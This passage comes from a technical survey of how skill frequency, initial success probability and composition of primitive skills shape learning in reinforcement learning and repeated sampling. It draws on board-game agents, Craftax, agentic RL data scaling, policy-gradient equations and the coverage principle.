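The quantization model, in which a network either has a skill or lacks it, predicts that loss will jump from low to high at some rank. Neumann and Gros found that it rises smoothly instead. They suggest that board positions are not independent skills, which seems right, since two positions that differ by one irrelevant piece require the same knowledge.

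The measured exponents also fall outside the range the model requires. It derives a power law for the loss from frequencies that fall as k^−(1+α) with α above zero, which means a Zipf exponent greater than 1. An exponent between 0.8 and 1.0 makes α zero or negative, so the derivation no longer works. This doesn't refute the model if positions are only stand-ins for skills, but it does mean the formula can't be used to predict from position counts how fast agents should improve.

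Neumann and Gros tried to connect the two exponents by experiment. AlphaZero picks each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the number of times the search visited the move and T is a setting called temperature. If one move has 200 visits and another has 100, the odds between them are 2 to 1 at T = 1, 4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 1,000 to 1 at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes agents repeat the same popular games, which steepens the tail of the frequency curve. It also changed how quickly playing strength rose with network size. Below T = 0.5 the chance of playing an optimal move stayed constant, so Neumann and Gros conclude that the changed frequencies caused the changed scaling.

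The relation between the exponents was not the straight line that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, a few popular games supplied 75 to 90 percent of all positions, so it is unclear how much the tail could matter. A more basic limitation is that the researchers changed the temperature only when testing trained agents. The experiment therefore shows that the mix of positions in a test affects measured strength, but not that the mix in training affects what an agent learns.

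### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces during play, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks. The last two kings in Checkers can be placed in only 992 ways, and many games pass through one of these positions. Nearly empty boards are therefore among the most frequent positions, even though a player can handle them with modest search and little knowledge.

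The effect is clearest in Oware. The hundred most frequent positions are all openings, but from about rank 164 onwards more than 80 percent are endgames. Small networks judged openings well and endgames badly, as one would expect if they ran out of capacity partway down the frequency ranking. Large networks judged endgames better than small networks did, but openings worse. During the training of the largest agent, its error on openings fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on endgames kept falling.

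Under the quantization model, a larger network keeps the common skills and adds rarer ones. The larger Oware agents instead lost accuracy on the most common positions. Neumann and Gros propose that this happened because the correct value of an opening position changes as the agent improves. An opening that leads to a draw between weak players may lead to a win between strong ones, whereas the result of a nearly finished game barely depends on skill. A large network could then get stuck with many accurate endgame estimates and outdated opening estimates. This is a hypothesis, and simply deleting late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. Still, the pattern distinguishes frequency from usefulness, because the endgames that the large networks fitted well contributed little to winning.

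### Frequency as an effect of skill

In reinforcement learning, designers choose which tasks to include and how often, but the model's own behaviour determines what happens in each attempt. If tasks of type i make up a share w_i of the attempts and the model solves them with probability p_i, then N attempts yield about

N · w_i · p_i

successes of that type. Designers set w_i, while training changes p_i.

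Suppose that 60 percent of a model's attempts during training go to a type of task it never solves, and 2 percent to a type it solves one time in ten. In 10,000 attempts, it earns no rewards from 6,000 attempts at the first type and 20 rewards from 200 attempts at the second. Training presents the first type thirty times as often, but that type provides no successes for the algorithm to reinforce. If the model later solves the second type 80 percent of the time, successes on that type rise from 20 to 160 per 10,000 attempts, although its share of attempts has not changed.

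AlphaZero largely avoids the problem of missing rewards because every game has an outcome. The network trains on that outcome at every position, however poor its estimate was, so each occurrence of a position supplies a target, as in pretraining. The board-game findings therefore support the frequency view under more favourable conditions than language models have when they learn from checkable tasks.

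A model can also stop gathering experience of something it once did often. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found an example in Craftax, a survival game with a series of levels. On most levels the player must defeat eight enemies before the door to the next one opens. On the first level the door is already open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier and earns rewards. With more training they learned to reach the door and mostly stopped fighting.

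During this transition, the better network size changed twice as training compute grew. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, the smaller one was ahead at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one led again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that agents swapped one skill for another and so did not need extra capacity. The smaller network uses less compute per step, so it could then benefit from seeing more of the game for the same budget. The rates at which agents defeated enemies and entered the next level fit this account, but they do not show whether the agents had forgotten how to fight or merely had no reason to.

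Fighting became rarer because the policy changed, not because the game's design made enemies rarer. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' language models converged on one style of answer and stopped writing the others. A frequency count taken at the start of training would not show either change, and a count taken at the end would not show that fighting was once the main source of progress.

Zheng and colleagues argue from this result that scaling laws need not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. But their predictions of overall performance held up fairly well. They scored agents with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, by comparing the returns of each pair of agents on the same game instances. Laws fitted at small scale predicted a Craftax score of 2,043 with ten times more compute, and the measured score was 2,088. With a hundred times more, the predicted score was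 2,267 and the measured score was 2,186. The Craftax anomaly is therefore stronger evidence against predicting how a particular skill develops than against predicting overall performance. The experiments used one algorithm and fairly simple game-playing networks, so they do not establish how often language models would show the same reversal.

### Letting designers set the frequencies

Researchers can isolate the effect of frequency by varying how often each object or task appears in training. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) did this with agents in simulated worlds. In one world, an agent enters a room with three objects and must lift the one named in an instruction. The researchers drew the objects from a set of 50, with weights inversely proportional to the cube of each object's rank, so the last object had 1/125,000 the weight of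 the first.

Agents trained with IMPALA, a standard algorithm, succeeded almost every time when objects appeared as often as they had in training. Their success rate fell to 65 percent when all 50 objects were equally likely and to 59 percent when only the ten rarest appeared. Choosing at random among three objects would succeed 33 percent of the time. Failures on rare objects barely lowered the training score because those objects appeared so seldom.

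The result was different with a milder skew, in a set of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks where the most common task came up 30 times as often as the rarest. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the IMPALA agent scored 0.32 on the six rarest tasks and 0.31 on all 30 weighted equally. When Chan and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, making the common ones rare, it scored 0.35 and 0.31. The agent therefore did no worse on rare tasks than on average. Frequency does seem to have helped on the most common tasks, because weighting the scores by training frequency raised the average to 0.55 in the first order and 0.45 in the second. But the tasks varied widely in difficulty, and practice at moving through one maze probably helps in another, so a task's frequency reflects only part of the agent's relevant experience.

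Chan and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a simple recognition task. Given a name and two objects, the agent had to walk to the named object, while a classifier had to report whether it was on the left or the right. On the rarest objects, the agent was correct 66 percent of the time and the classifier 64 percent, so the agent's control over its own experience made almost no difference here. This match may depend on how easily the agent could earn rewards, since going to either object at random would succeed half the time.

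Even in these worlds, an agent's exposure to an event depends on more than how often the event occurs. Some algorithms store past experience and train more often on whatever produced large prediction errors, so an event that happens once can contribute to many updates. For one such algorithm, on a task of putting objects in boxes, removing this priority lowered success on the rarest objects from 44 to 36 percent.

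### Counting data for language-model agents

For language models, the closest thing to a frequency law in reinforcement learning comes from work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling exponent to each of three quantities: the number of distinct environments, the number of distinct tasks, and the average number of rollouts for each task-environment pair. Distinct environments are software settings that differ in their tools, stored data, responses to actions or checking program. None of the three quantities is a measure of how often a skill occurs.

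They used −log(success rate) on held-out tasks as the loss L and fitted

L(D) = K · D^−α + L_∞,

where D is the quantity they varied and L_∞ is a floor that more of it cannot remove. Each fit used six values of D over a 32-fold range, with three training runs at each value. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. If these are right, doubling the number of environments removes about 25 percent of the reducible loss, doubling the tasks removes 16 percent, and doubling the rollouts removes 7 percent. He and colleagues found the same ordering with other models and kinds of task, and they claim only the ordering, not the exact values.

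The steepest gain came as repetition fell. Training visited each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 environments and 1,000 times when there were 256. The total numbers of rollouts and distinct tasks stayed the same. This counts against a law based on how often a model trains in each environment, but not against one based on skills, because a skill that all the environments require could occur equally often in both runs.

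The exponents may be unreliable because they do not fit other success rates that He and colleagues report for the same model and domain. In preliminary runs, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1 to 31.2 percent, a slope of only about 0.06 on their loss scale. A separate comparison of pools with 16 and 256 environments, with success rates of 27.8 and 34.5 percent, gives about 0.07. In the main experiment, however, they report slopes of 0.36 to 0.44 between neighbouring points, before subtracting any floor. In the preliminary runs, quadrupling the rollouts per pairing from 2 to 8 also raised success more than quadrupling the environments did, by 5.2 points against 3.1. These increases start at different places on their curves, so they do not establish the opposite ordering, but they weaken the evidence for the published one.

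In a simpler comparison that does not rely on fitted curves, He and colleagues trained agents to fix software, always with 64 environments and the same compute. When all 64 were variants of a single code repository, the agents solved 18.0 percent of problems from unfamiliar repositories. With eight variants of each of eight repositories, they solved 26.1 percent. Variety helped even though the amount of practice stayed the same, much as diverse reasoning text helped more than repeated examples in the pretraining experiments of Akter and colleagues. An account based on experience would need to count how many different contexts a model practises a skill in, as well as how often it practises.

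### The missing test

None of these experiments trained a language model on many skills at deliberately unequal frequencies during reinforcement learning and recorded when it learned each one. Zhang and colleagues came closest by varying the share of school problems among the reinforcement-learning tasks, but they did so in only one setting and compared separate models rather than skills within one model.

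A direct test would take many types of task that a model initially solves equally often, give some types a hundred times as many attempts as others, and measure how many updates each type needs to reach the same success rate. If learning depends only on the number of attempts, the rare types should need about a hundred times as many updates. Repeating the run with the frequent and rare types swapped, as Chan and colleagues did with their 30 tasks, would separate the effect of frequency from any differences in difficulty that the initial success rates missed.

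## The view that success probability takes the place of frequency

A test of frequency has to hold the initial success rate fixed, because reinforcement learning does little for a task that the model almost never solves. Some theories go further and treat the success probability p itself as the controlling variable. When p is low, a finished model also needs many samples to produce a correct answer, so p should govern both reinforcement learning and repeated sampling.

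Suppose a model solves one task once in ten attempts and another once in ten thousand. If it attempts both equally often during reinforcement learning, it should learn the first much sooner, even if both were equally common in the pretraining text. How much sooner depends on the training algorithm.

### How long a rare success takes to grow

The following calculation is an illustration, with one task and only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The model gives the right answer with probability

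p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ),

where θ is its only adjustable parameter. This is a two-option softmax policy; language models use the same function, with many more options, to choose each token. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is p.

Plain policy gradient, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, changes θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is p(1 − p). A change in θ then changes p by the same slope. With suitable units of time,

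dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Rarity slows learning in two ways here. A rare success contributes little to the gradient, and a given change in θ hardly changes a probability near zero. While p is small, the equation is approximately dp/dt = p², which gives t = 1/p0 − 1/p. The success probability therefore rises sharply after a time of about 1/p0.

GRPO, an algorithm widely used for language models, divides rewards by their standard deviation, which here is √(p(1 − p)). The equation becomes dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), and the time to take off grows as 1/√p0. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's answers rather than its parameters. In this example it divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate. The equation is then dp/dt = p(1 − p), and the time to take off grows only as log(1/p0).

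Solving the three equations exactly gives the time needed to reach a success probability of one half:

| Update rule | From p0 = 0.01 | From p0 = 0.0001 | Growth with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 10,017 | 1/p0 |
| Rewards divided by standard deviation | 20 | 200 | 1/√p0 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 9.2 | log(1/p0) |

The units are arbitrary, and developers choose a separate step size for each algorithm, so times are best compared within each row. Lowering the initial success probability a hundredfold multiplies the time by about 93, 10 and 2 in the three rows, respectively.

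The curve is sigmoidal in each case, with p rising slowly at first, fastest at one half, and slowly again near 1. The plain policy gradient curve is the most abrupt. If p starts at 0.0001, it stays below 10 percent for more than 99.8 percent of the time it takes to reach one half. Someone who tested the model occasionally would see a long period of failure and then sudden success, much as in the quantization model, but p0 would determine when the success came.

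Frequency still affects the delay. If the task makes up a share w of all attempts, the delay under plain policy gradient is about 1/(w · p0), so doubling w shortens it as much as doubling p0 does.

### When several methods partly work

With more than two options, a common mediocre method can hold back a rare good one. Suppose one method always works but accounts for only 1 percent of rollouts, another works 80 percent of the time and accounts for 90 percent, and the remaining 9 percent of rollouts always fail. The average reward is 0.73. Plain policy gradient changes each method's score in the softmax by its share of rollouts times its advantage, which is its success rate minus the average reward. The score rises by 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 for the perfect method and by 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063 for the mediocre one, so the perfect method becomes rarer at first. If the model instead copied its correct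 rollouts exactly, as in the filtering rule that produced doubling odds on the parity task, the perfect method's share would rise to 1.4 percent in one round.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options and exact gradients, without sampling noise. The policy was close to the best one after 100 iterations from a good starting point, but from a bad one it needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape a suboptimal option, and the probability of the best option fell before it rose. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best policy, with a guarantee that does not weaken as the number of options grows.

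Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute the delay partly to how training responds to failures. Lowering the probability of a failed option raises the probability of the others, and most of the increase can go to the option that already dominates. Their method weights each update by its advantage times its surprisal, which is large for improbable choices. For single-step choices among a fixed set of options, they prove that a limiting form of this method escapes this dominance in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The proof assumes that each option has its own parameters, whereas a language model's responses share parameters. In a small image-classification test with a shared network, however, the method also recovered faster from bad starting points.

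### What a batch of rollouts can detect

The equations above use the exact gradient, which includes a contribution from the right answer however rare it is. A real algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of n rollouts. When p = 0.001, about 1.6 percent of batches of 16 contain a success. When p = 0.0001, about 0.16 percent do, or one batch in 625.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show how far an algorithm can compensate for a low success probability, p, by giving rare successes more weight. They treat several algorithms as ways of increasing some function of p. Plain policy gradient increases p itself, an idealised GRPO increases the arcsine of √p, and a method that averages only over correct rollouts approximately increases log p. The slope of each function is the weight that the algorithm gives to a task, and at p = 0.0001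 these weights are proportional to 1, 100 and 10,000.

A small batch cannot produce such large weights. By Davis and Recht's formula for n rollouts, GRPO's weight levels off at √(n − 1) when p is far below 1/n. With 16 rollouts the weight is 3.9 instead of 100, and the time of 200 in the table becomes about 2,600. In this range the delay under GRPO grows as 1/p0, as it does under plain policy gradient. The natural gradient's logarithmic time also depends on knowing the exact gradient, because an algorithm that learns from successes cannot improve until it samples one. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient can make progress.

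The logarithm also connects training to repeated sampling. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the identity

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so an algorithm that increases log p improves a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves only pass@1. A batch of n rollouts can estimate roughly the first n terms, so adding rollouts changes the objective as well as reducing noise. In experiments on mathematical reasoning with a perfect checker, the resulting method needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same pass@k.

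### Whether extra weight on rare successes helps

The simple theory implies that how tasks are weighted should matter most when success is rare. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tested this by comparing algorithms that favour tasks of middling difficulty, including GRPO, with ones that favour hard tasks. On arithmetic puzzles, a base model with 3 billion parameters started at about 2.5 percent accuracy. GRPO raised this to about 74 percent, and the best of the algorithms that favour hard tasks raised it to about 80 percent. Favouring hard tasks also worked better on GSM8K for a model that started below 2 percent. The choice made no noticeable difference for two models that started at 30 and 40 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

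The size of the benefit fits the theory, but its timing does not. On the puzzles, all the algorithms progressed at a similar rate for the first 150 to 200 steps. Those that favoured hard tasks pulled ahead only after accuracy reached about 74 percent. Heckel and colleagues suggest that the extra weight helped with problems the model still rarely solved at that stage. It did not make average accuracy start rising sooner, although the one-task equations would suggest that it should. An average of 2.5 percent may include many tasks that the model already solves fairly often, and these could start the rise under any algorithm.

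Weighting also made little difference in a larger test. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing rewards by the standard deviation for each problem, dividing them by the standard deviation for the whole batch, and leaving them undivided. The three versions performed similarly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The theory predicts no large difference if most of the problems were within the model's reach.

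### The coverage principle

Repeated sampling involves no training, so it offers a cleaner setting for the success-probability view. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Coverage Principle* what a pretrained model needs for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model produces N responses and a checker keeps the best one. With a perfect checker and a right-or-wrong task, the method's success rate is pass@N.

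Coverage is how much probability the model gives to good responses. Chen and colleagues measure where it falls short with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ].

Here x is a prompt, π is a distribution of good responses, y is a response drawn from π, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of good responses that are at least N times less probable under the model than under π, so a small value means good coverage. The ratio matters because a long answer can have many acceptable wordings, each improbable. A model covers them well if it gives each one a probability not too far below π's.

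In the simplest case, each prompt has exactly one good response, and Cov_N is the share of prompts on which the model produces it with probability 1/N or less. If that probability is 1/N and N is large, the model produces the response at least once in N attempts about 63 percent of the time, and in 5N attempts more than 99 percent of the time. If the probability is 1/(100N), N attempts are enough only about 1 percent of the time. Best-of-N therefore fails mostly on prompts where the probability is well below 1/N. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with a number of samples proportional to N, the reward best-of-N loses relative to π is within constant factors of Cov_N. In this sense, good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

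Cross-entropy, the average prediction error that pretraining minimises, can rank models differently from coverage. Suppose model A produces the one correct response with probability 0.1 on every prompt. Model B produces it with probability 0.9 on nine prompts out of ten and one in a million on the tenth. The average of −log p is 2.30 for A and 1.48 for B, so B has the lower cross-entropy. But with 100 attempts per prompt, A has better coverage, because it solves nearly every prompt and B solves about 90 percent.

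Cross-entropy averages the log-ratio between the data and model distributions, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio exceeds a limit. A few extreme cases can dominate the average. Suppose a response occurs once in a million examples and the model, having never seen it, gives it probability zero. The average log-ratio is infinite, but the model fails to cover only one response in a million. Cross-entropy over a whole response also sums the small errors at each token, so it tends to grow with length. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess cross-entropy of trained models grew in proportion to response length, but their coverage at a fixed N did not get worse. Within a single training run, excess cross-entropy kept falling even when coverage got worse.

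These theorems apply to best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues say that the role of coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood, though researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Reinforcement learning on one task can raise the success probability on another, which repeated sampling from an unchanged model cannot do.

### Reward curves over a whole training run

Khatri and colleagues looked for a law that would predict average performance during reinforcement learning. In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the reward R after training compute C with

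R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the initial reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If the initial reward is 30 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent and B = 1, the reward is 45 percent at C_mid, 52.5 percent with three times as much compute and 57 percent with nine times as much.

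For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. They measured success on held-out problems from the same dataset. Some design choices changed the ceiling, A. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as how rewards were normalised, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

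This is good evidence that average reward can follow a predictable curve, but it is little evidence about how rare successes become common. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them, and slow growth from a low p0 should appear mainly in that early phase. The curve also averages over many problems, some of which may improve while others do not.

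Near its middle, the sigmoid is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This gives the log-linear law,

R(C) = R_0 + B_lin · log(C/C_ref),

where R_0 is now the reward at a reference compute C_ref and B_lin is the slope. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Between a quarter and three quarters of the total gain, the tangent at the midpoint differs from the sigmoid by at most 2.5 percent of that gain. Further out the two separate, because the straight line has no ceiling and would eventually predict a success rate above 100 percent.

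*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both laws from a simplified account of reasoning, in which a model first selects a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to produce an answer. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that are valid for the task more likely, and their total probability p grows at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]². This is the same equation as for plain policy gradient with two answers, because the valid strategies together act as one option and the invalid ones as the other.

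The derivation also assumes that there is only one training prompt and that the model's skill at carrying out strategies has stopped changing by the time the analysis starts. It assumes that all valid strategies work equally well, and that strategies are equally probable within the valid group and within the invalid group. Finally, it assumes that the penalty for drifting from the starting model is very small and that what the model learns on the training prompt helps on the test tasks. Under these conditions, both laws approximate the reward over a limited range of p, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. According to Cheng and colleagues, the error stays below 1 percent for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide.

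The error bounds make the laws plausible but do not favour them over other laws, because a straight line fits almost any smooth curve with an error of this order over a short enough range. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the linear and sigmoid laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs with a 14-billion-parameter base model, and both fitted almost perfectly, so the early data did not distinguish them either. When training continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off like a sigmoid. The predictions were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but less so for coding and planning.

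The initial success probability can affect the ceiling as well as the timing. Many algorithms penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that under GRPO with such a penalty, the success probability in each round depends on its value in the previous round and in the reference model. For ordinary reward with a penalty of strength β, Cheng and colleagues' formulas imply that training multiplies the initial odds of success by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, the odds increase by a factor of 148, which raises a success probability of 1 percent to about 60 percent, but one of 0.01 percent to only 1.5 percent. Khatri and colleagues used no such penalty in their basic algorithm, so the ceilings they measured must have other causes.

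### Why repeated sampling follows a power law

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Researchers often find that the average failure rate over a whole benchmark falls more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of success probabilities across tasks.

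Suppose first that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is

1 / (k + 1).

Reducing the failure rate to 10 percent takes 9 attempts, reaching 1 percent takes 99, and reaching 0.1 percent takes 999. If every task had p = 0.5, 10 attempts would be enough to get below 0.1 percent. The decline is slow because the easy tasks tend to be solved first. Among the tasks that remain unsolved after k attempts, the average success probability is 1/(k + 2), so after 99 failures the next attempt has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

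In general, how the failure rate falls depends on how many tasks have a success probability p close to zero. Suppose the density of tasks near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), where b is a positive constant. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have p below about 1/k. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/k gives a share proportional to k^−b, so the failure rate falls as a power law with exponent b. The even spread is the case b = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a failure rate that follows a power law with exponent b also implies a density of this form near zero. They state the result for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.

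They tested the explanation on 128 problems from the MATH dataset, using many attempts by Pythia models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. Both results must occur if attempts are independent and success probability varies enough across problems. The measured success probabilities are more informative, because their distribution had a tail near zero of roughly the shape the explanation requires. In separate data on attempts to get past models' safety training, one model lacked such a tail, because repeated attempts succeeded on every prompt. Its failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

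The tail is hard to observe directly because, with 1,000 attempts per problem, a success probability of one in ten thousand usually looks the same as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution that matches the number of problems in this unobserved range. Forecasts for much larger k depend on that distribution having the right shape in that range.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, obtained the same kind of power law, with exponents of about 0.35 for several language models on mathematics and coding. He also showed that a different assumption can fit the same curves: successive attempts at a task are correlated, so each new attempt counts for less. However, attempts sampled separately from an unchanged model are independent, so variation between tasks is the more convincing explanation.

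When the exponent b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed per task is infinite, because a few nearly impossible tasks dominate the average. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model works on each task until it succeeds, the number of tasks it solves grows only as the budget raised to the power b. With b = 0.35, ten times the budget solves about 2.2 times as many. If the model instead makes one attempt at each unsolved task in turn, the number grows in proportion to the budget for as long as new tasks are available. The success probabilities are the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from not using most of the budget on the hardest tasks.

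### The counterpart of the Zipf tail

The tail of small success probabilities plays the same role here as the tail of rare skills in frequency models. Levi starts from a model by Hutter in which a network learns a feature the first time it appears in training and features follow Zipf's law. With D training examples, the chance that a feature of frequency f never appears is (1 − f)^D, which has the same form as the chance that k attempts all fail.

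The exponents match too. In the quantization model, the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). The share of test examples that require a skill with frequency f below a small value x is proportional to x^b, where b = α/(1 + α). The density of f across test examples is therefore proportional to f^(b−1) near zero.

| | Frequency model | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between cases | frequency f of the required skill | success probability p of the task |
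| What a developer can increase | training examples, D | attempts, k |
| Chance of failure in one case | (1 − f)^D | (1 − p)^k |
| Density near zero | f^(b−1) | p^(b−1) |
| Average failure | D^−b | k^−b |

For α = 0.4, b is 0.29, the same exponent that the quantization model gives for data. A power law in performance is therefore not enough to determine which quantity is responsible.

Reinforcement learning could produce a similar pattern. If performance on each task starts to rise quickly after a time of about 1/p0, and tasks do not affect one another, the tasks not learned by time t are mostly those with p0 below 1/t. Their share falls as t^−b. Late in training, the remaining distance to the ceiling in the sigmoid law also falls as a power of compute, with exponent B. On this simplified account, the distribution of initial success probabilities would determine B.

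A success probability depends on the model and the task, while a skill's frequency in a text is the same for every model trained on that text. Learning also accumulates in the frequency account, but in repeated sampling the model is no better at the thousandth attempt than at the first.

### What explains the initial success probability

Critics can object that a base model gets its success probability, p0, from pretraining. If frequency in the pretraining text determines p0, then frequency still explains learning and p0 is just an intermediate step. Chen and colleagues' theory relies on such a dependence. It assumes that the pretraining distribution already contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability and shows how a model can inherit that coverage, but it does not explain why the text has it.

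Still, success probability can be more informative than frequency, even though frequency is one of its causes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base model's success probability predicted which of the deeper problems were useful for reinforcement learning. The frequency of whole problems could not predict this because it was zero for all the deeper problems.

A stronger objection is that p0 may not be enough to predict improvement. If it were, two tasks with the same p0 and the same amount of practice should improve by the same amount. But success can come from a lucky guess as well as from a method worth learning, as on the parity task, where short answers were right half the time. Two of Zhao and colleagues' base models also started with a similar mix of answers but converged on different styles.

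Training on one task can also raise success on another, so a task's own p0 is not enough to predict how much it will improve. In Cheng and colleagues' account of training on a single prompt, the change in log-odds on another task equals the change on the training prompt multiplied by a constant c, which measures how similarly the model represents the two. Suppose training raises success on one task from 1 to 99 percent, and a related task that is not trained on starts at 0.01 percent. If c = 1, success on the related task rises to about 50 percent. If c = 0.5, it reaches only about 1 percent.

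For tasks with many steps, p0 also depends on how reliably the model completes each step, and this reliability can improve even if the complete problem becomes no more common in the training text.

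## The view that composition and prerequisite skills take the place of frequency

Zhang and colleagues' models learned to solve arithmetic problems longer than any in their pretraining text, but each operation in those problems had appeared in that text many times. Supporters of a compositional view think that reinforcement learning produces many new abilities in this way. They argue that a model can learn a task it has never seen if it already has the primitive skills, which are the single steps or operations that can be tested separately from the task. The task's difficulty then depends on the number of steps and how they fit together, not on how often the whole task appears in text.

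### Why counts of whole tasks run out

Suppose there are 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as reversing it or removing its vowels. They can be applied in 625 sequences of two and 390,625 sequences of four. If the training text contains a million exercises each for single functions, pairs and sequences of four, spread evenly, each function appears alone 40,000 times, each pair 1,600 times, and each sequence of four only two or three times. A frequency model that treats every sequence as a separate skill predicts that a network will learn the single functions and perhaps the pairs, but hardly any of the sequences of four. But a network that has learned the functions and a general way of chaining them could attempt all of them.

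Long chains are fragile, though. With independent errors and no corrections, a task with m steps succeeds with probability q^m, where q is the reliability of each step:

| Reliability of each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If the success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 50 to 90 percent and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 360 times as often. This could happen even if the whole task never appeared in the training text. The figure is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent. If errors cluster in the same attempts, more attempts contain no errors, and a model that checks its work can correct a mistake.

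A model can also know every step and still fail to connect them, for example by skipping one or applying them in the wrong order. If it makes each connection correctly with probability j, the formula becomes

p = q^m · j^(m−1).

If a model gets each step right with probability q = 0.9 and each connection between steps right with probability j = 0.5, it completes a ten-step task about 0.07 percent of the time. If it always got the connections right, it would succeed 35 percent of the time. Practice on single steps can raise q, but the model can practise connections only on tasks with at least two steps.

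### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to connect steps it already knows. They wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could not guess from the name what a function did.

The researchers taught the model single functions by supervised fine-tuning. The model saw a function's definition and worked out its result on a string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on the remaining 116,000 or so examples, so it had to remember what each function name stood for. They then divided the functions into two groups, using one for reinforcement learning and the other for testing. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward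 only if its final string was correct.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90 percent of problems with one function, but less than 25 percent of those with two and almost none with more. If it had combined the functions without further error, it would have solved about 81 percent of pairs. After reinforcement learning on pairs, by contrast, the model solved 64 percent of new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5 to about 30 percent on sequences of three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on sequences of four, although the training included neither.

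Before this training, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for instance by working through only one function, and misread how the functions were nested in over 35 percent. Afterwards it never ignored the composition, and most of its errors were within a single function. In terms of the formula, training raised j until q became the main limit.

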